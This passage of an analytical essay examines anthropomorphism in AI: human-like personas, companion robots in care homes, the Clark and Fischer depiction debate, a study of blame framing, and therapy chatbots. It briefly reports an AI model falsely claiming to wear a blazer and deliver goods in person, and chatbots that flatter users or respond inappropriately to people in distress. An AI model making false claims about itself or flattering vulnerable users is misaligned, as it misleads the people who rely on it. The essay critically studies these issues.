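One of their own examples, however, shows why the critics are worried. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Thinking of the Assistant as a human character explains why the model wrote this, even though it is absurd as a description of the software. Researchers can use psychological language to predict what a system writes even when its statements about itself are false, and a researcher who gets used to the language may stop checking whether those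 statements are true.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for, and whether the network might have its own goals behind the character. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an appealing Assistant. In a short statement, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. This is evidence about methods that start from human writing, and other methods might give different results.

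### How deep the difference still is

"Anthropomorphism in AI" (2020) assumed that AI differs fundamentally from human intelligence. This is still true of their mechanisms, and the defenders of psychological terms agree. Marks and colleagues write that neural networks are very different from human brains and are trained in a way quite unlike biological evolution or human learning.

The gap in generalisation that Salles and Farisco relied on in 2024 has narrowed, so their argument is now much weaker as a claim about what the systems can do. Differences between how the systems fail and how people fail may last longer. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work by McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models' accuracy depends on how probable the examples and tasks are in their training text. This was true even of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model built for reasoning. Tests designed for people can easily miss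 this weakness, so in this case comparing the models with people does hide something important.

Ibrahim and Cheng also give examples, which the 2020 article lacked, of designs that researchers may have neglected because they were thinking of people. Language models usually break text into pieces of words, and Ibrahim and Cheng call this a human-like choice that has drawn attention away from processing raw bytes. This example is doubtful, because Fraser reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 splits "Anthropomorphism" into "Anth", "rop", "om" and "orphism", which no human reader would do. Their other example is better. Researchers got models to solve problems by writing out the steps in words, as a pupil might. An alternative is to feed the model's internal numbers straight back into it without turning them into words. People can read verbal steps, an advantage that Ibrahim and Cheng don't weigh here.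 Still, someone who assumes that reasoning must happen in language is less likely to try the alternative.

Salles and Farisco have not withdrawn the 2020 complaint about the language of AI researchers. Since then they have mostly just changed their emphasis, from diagnosing the problem to proposing how two fields could clarify the language together. They have also extended the complaint to living tissue. After some researchers used the word "sentience" for cultures of human and mouse neurons whose activity adapted towards a goal, Salles and Farisco urged the same caution there as in AI, since the word can mislead even when it is applied to real neurons.

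## Human-like machines, deception and responsibility

"Anthropomorphism in AI" criticizes the words researchers use, but the same complaint can be made about how machines are designed. If a researcher can mislead readers by writing that a machine understands, a company can presumably mislead customers by building one that looks as if it does. A scientist who reads the word "sentience" in a paper about neurons can look up how its writers define it, whereas someone whose robot hangs its head as she leaves the room has no definition to look up, because nobody has made a claim in words.

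### A robot that looks sad

Suppose a company sells a small companion robot to care homes. When its microphone picks up the word "goodbye", it lowers its head, dims its eyes and plays a falling tone. Nothing resembling a feeling occurs inside it. Mrs Ellis, a resident, often stays another ten minutes when this happens. Is the company deceiving her?

If deception requires an intention to create a false belief, whether the designers tried to deceive her depends on what they wanted. They did if they wanted her to believe that the robot would miss her, but not if they only wanted a charming toy, or wanted her to use it more and never thought about what she would believe. This matches how we judge liars, but it excuses a company that learns from its own trials that half the residents think the robot is unhappy, and sells it unchanged. Outsiders also rarely know what a design team intended.

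We could instead judge deception by what the user believes. A lie that nobody believes is only an attempt at deception, so perhaps the robot deceives Mrs Ellis only if she comes to believe that it is sad. If she knows that it feels nothing and stays because the performance amuses her, it doesn't deceive her, but the same product would deceive her neighbour, who has dementia, if the neighbour believed that it was sad. A false belief can't be sufficient either, because a man who decides that his kettle is sad has made his own mistake.

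On the remaining view, a predictable false impression is enough for deception. The company would be responsible if it could foresee that a fair number of its customers would take the sadness for real, whether or not it wanted them to. The robot would probably fail this test in a care home, where many residents have dementia, but it would pass in a robotics laboratory. Consumer law often treats misleading advertising in a similar way. The test is vague about how many people must misunderstand, and it stretches the word "deception" to cover carelessness. Still, it seems the best of these tests for deciding what a company may sell, while intention matters more for deciding how much to blame the designers.

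Some cases meet every test for deception. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which participants told a chatbot more about themselves, and rated the conversation as more emotionally supportive, when the researchers led them to believe it was human. The researchers intended this false belief, the participants formed it, and anyone could have predicted that they would. Mrs Ellis's case is harder because nobody has told her anything false, and she may know that the robot is a machine. Psychologists disagree about what people in her position believe.

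### Puppets or real agents

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and Kerstin Fischer, of the University of Southern Denmark, proposed in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that people treat social robots as depictions of social agents, much as they treat puppets or characters in a play. The journal published their proposal with commentaries and a reply, a full exchange that the 2020 article seems to lack.

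In their reply, *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) distinguish the prop, which is the physical machine, from the character, which is the being it represents. The humanoid robot Nao has loudspeakers where its ears should be and cameras in its forehead and mouth, but people ignore this and talk to a character who appears to see with his eyes and hear with his ears. When a motor lowers the head of Mrs Ellis's robot, the character it represents is sad.

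Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) reject this view in *People treat social robots as real social agents*. They find it "fun to consider" how people depict robots, but hold that when something moves and talks, people interact with it as an authentic agent with a mind.

Clark and Fischer first reply that saying a robot is "seen as" a real agent implies that it isn't one, and that Eng and colleagues therefore agree with them. This is a poor argument, because a judge whom everyone sees as fair may well be fair. Even if the robot is not a real agent, that would not settle the dispute, which is about what people take it to be.

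Clark and Fischer's comparison with fiction is much better. Students often cried at a clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, although they knew the story was invented. Clark sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters on television. An audience at *Hamlet* feels shock when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but nobody calls for help. Similarly, owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, have described it as a pal and a member of the family, but Clark and Fischer say these owners still recognise it as artificial.

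We therefore can't use people's strong feelings about a robot to decide between the two views. Surveys may not help either. In one, people rated how far various gadgets had free will, including a pillow that its owner can program to "hug". Clark and Fischer think these people were speaking metaphorically and would have said no if asked whether the pillow literally had free will. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. Better evidence would be conduct that makes sense only if the robot's feelings are real. Mrs Ellis's extra ten minutes may be like Clark's shouting, but if she cancels a visit to her daughter so that the robot won't be lonely, she is doing more than watching a performance.

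Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor, of the University of South Carolina, raised a different objection in their commentary. Drivers beg or scold a car that won't start, though the car depicts nobody, so anthropomorphism rather than depiction could explain how people behave towards robots. Clark and Fischer reply that the driver isn't interacting socially, because the car doesn't coordinate with him. They add that he can give the car whatever traits he likes, whereas people who interpret a depiction try to work out what its maker meant.

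If people understand a depiction by recognising its maker's purpose, the depiction is honest only when they can tell that it is a depiction. Clark and Fischer conclude that however human-like robots become, they will always be artifacts that depict agents, and that to frame them otherwise "would be to engage in deception".

On Clark and Fischer's view, the robot's drooping head is no more deceptive than an actor's tears, as long as someone has explained that it is a performance. Any deception would come from the way the company presents the robot, for example in a brochure promising that it will miss you. Clark and Fischer rely on such explanations elsewhere too. When two commentators suggested that a twelfth-century person would take a robot for a real agent, they answered that people now meet robots together with an explanation of what they are, and that the same explanation would have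 worked in the twelfth century. An explanation may not work for Mrs Ellis's neighbour, who may have forgotten it by the afternoon.

If Eng and colleagues are right, an honest introduction achieves much less, because people will treat the robot as having a mind whatever they read in the brochure. The obvious remedy would then be to make the robot less expressive. But people can treat something as an agent without believing that it is one. If Mrs Ellis knows that the robot feels nothing and still can't bring herself to leave, the company is exploiting her reaction without deceiving her. That would be better described as manipulation, which can be just as wrong as deception.

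The two views are also easier to combine than the exchange suggests. Clark and Fischer accept that some reactions are automatic, like the lurch in the stomach when the camera in an IMAX film passes over a mountain ridge. They add that the illusion breaks when something goes wrong. When a robot stops moving, people have to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died, and they may change their minds from one minute to the next.

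Such breakdowns remind people that they are dealing with a machine. Clark and Fischer could count on them because, as they wrote in 2023, no computer could yet hold a proper conversation, but that is now out of date. A chatbot that converses fluently for hours gives its user few such reminders, so the comparison with puppets is less reassuring for chatbots than for the robots Clark and Fischer had in mind.

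### Who gets the blame

Grammar can shift blame between people. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, readers blamed a Mrs Smith more for a fire, and held her liable for more money, when the text said that she "toppled the candle" than when it said that "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor, who had earlier studied robots, asked in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) whether agentive framing, which presents an AI system as the one who acts, also shifts blame from a company to its product.

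For their one experiment, they recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes and analysed the answers of 122, leaving out those who didn't finish or couldn't recall the main facts. Everyone read a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from a company called Health A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. Fifty-seven students read that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while the other 65 read that "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure" was "generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and how much experience they themselves had with AI.

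The average ratings barely differed between the two wordings. Students rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 with the agentive wording and 49.1 with the other. They rated the company's at 72.1 and 69.3, so they held the company slightly more responsible when the story presented the AI as the agent, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor had predicted.

Petersen and Almor's positive results come from regression models that include experience. They used these models because the ratings clustered at values such as 0, 50 and 100, which makes averages uninformative. In the model for the AI's responsibility, the effect of the wording depended on experience (z = 2.13, p = 0.032): students with little experience blamed the AI more after the agentive version, but those with more experience did not. In the model for the company's responsibility, they report that the agentive wording reduced blame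 (z = −2.01, p = 0.036), especially among more experienced students (z = 2.42, p = 0.015).

They give no separate effect size for the wording. The full statistical model of the AI's responsibility has a pseudo-R² of about 0.12, a rough measure of how much better it fits the ratings than a model without predictors. Experience alone probably accounts for much of that improvement. The quarter of students with the least experience rated the AI's responsibility at 60 on average, and the quarter with the most rated it at 34.

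The result for the company matters more in practice, but it is less reliable. A negative coefficient for wording and a positive one for its interaction with experience would ordinarily mean that the effect of wording shrinks or reverses as experience increases, but Petersen and Almor say the effect grows. Perhaps they coded the variables unusually, or one of the signs is a misprint. Until someone resolves this or repeats the experiment, their conclusion that the wording led everyone to blame the company less is stronger than the reported coefficients justify.

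The two stories also differ in content, not just grammar. Only the agentive version calls the advice an error, and only the second version says that the company created Dr. A.I. and that the advice drew on "the company's data". A student who blamed the company more after reading the second version may have done so only because it mentions the company more.

Petersen and Almor infer that the less experienced students anthropomorphized the AI, because experience should make no difference if the effect were purely grammatical. But they never asked the students whether Dr. A.I. had a mind, and scores on a standard questionnaire about the general tendency to anthropomorphize didn't help to predict blame. The findings also provide little evidence about engineers, because half the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100, and the paper's charts count anyone above about 20 as experienced.

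Petersen and Almor cite a study by Kopp and colleagues in which factory workers perceived a robot as more human-like if the description said that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than if it said that "UR-5" was in idle mode. The same team didn't find this effect in technology students. Experience may explain the difference, but the two studies also used somewhat different methods.

The paper isn't a reply to "Anthropomorphism in AI", which it doesn't cite, but it tries to measure how human terms for AI affect readers, which the 2020 article did not. Salles, Evers and Farisco were mostly concerned that these terms distort people's understanding of AI. Petersen and Almor add a more practical concern. They suggest that the terms could also help a company escape blame, and they note that some companies have already denied legal responsibility for what their AI tells people. The evidence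 for this is still thin, and it concerns sentences like "Dr. A.I. made an error" more than technical terms like "learning" or "neural network".

Their experiment leaves out what is probably the best wording. The version without an acting AI uses the passive voice, which tends to hide who is responsible. A journalist could instead make the company the agent by writing that Health A.I. released a program that recommended a dangerous cure.

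### Chatbots that comfort people

Chatbots for mental health, the subject of the October 2026 pieces in *AJOB Neuroscience*, raise questions of both deception and blame. The Philosophy Paperboy lists at least ten of these pieces but doesn't name an article that they respond to. Several of the titles concern autonomy, one mentions surveys and another mentions the interpretation of public support, so the pieces are probably responding to a survey of public opinion about such chatbots.

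Two of the titles directly concern human-like design. Kevin Doherty of Temple University wrote *Maybe Therapeutic Chatbots Should Be Human-Like*, whose subtitle refers to "the goods of AI sycophancy" in therapy, where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. This might help someone too ashamed to talk to anybody, who may need to hear agreement before she can bear a challenge.

But a therapist also has to disagree at times, for instance with a patient who is sure that his neighbours are poisoning him. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, found that several commercially available chatbots responded inappropriately, and they connect this with the models' tendency to please. Newer models may do better. A chatbot can also be human-like without being sycophantic. Good human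 therapists are warm without agreeing to everything, so arguing that a chatbot should be warm doesn't imply that it should flatter its users.

Federico Zilio and Eugenia Stefanello, of the University of Padova, titled their response *The Empathy Paradox in AI Mental Health Support*. Psychologists have described a paradox that fits this title. According to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text as less empathic if they think AI produced it. They also prefer empathy from a human, even if they sometimes have to wait for it.

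If comfort works less well when users remember that it comes from a chatbot, as these findings suggest, a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to let them forget. The experiment Dolan reports suggests a similar incentive, since people confided more when they thought they were talking to a person. A company can benefit from this without lying, by giving the chatbot a human name and a typing delay and mentioning that it is software once, on the first screen. Whether this counts as deception again depends on the test used. Perhaps nobody intends a false belief, and most users would say, if asked, that the chatbot is a program. But a company that serves many distressed people can predict that some of them will come to think that someone cares about them.

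*The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, points out that such chatbots simulate therapeutic conversations, or even relationships, but can't meet the ethical requirements that go with them. This problem remains even if every user knows that the chatbot is a machine. Clark and Fischer's comparison with the theatre helps to explain why it is serious. An audience watching an actor play a therapist loses nothing if he has no licence, because nobody in the audience is his patient. The user of a therapy chatbot has a real illness and tells it real secrets, even if the therapist is only depicted. A human therapist would owe her confidentiality and have to act if she were in danger. If the chatbot can't owe her anything, those duties have to fall on the company that runs it.

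So it matters how people describe such products when something goes wrong. "The chatbot told her to stop taking her tablets" may be accurate, but it makes the chatbot sound like a therapist who gave bad advice. If Petersen and Almor are even partly right, some readers will blame the chatbot, which can't compensate anyone or lose a licence. A reporter can avoid this by naming the company in the same sentence.
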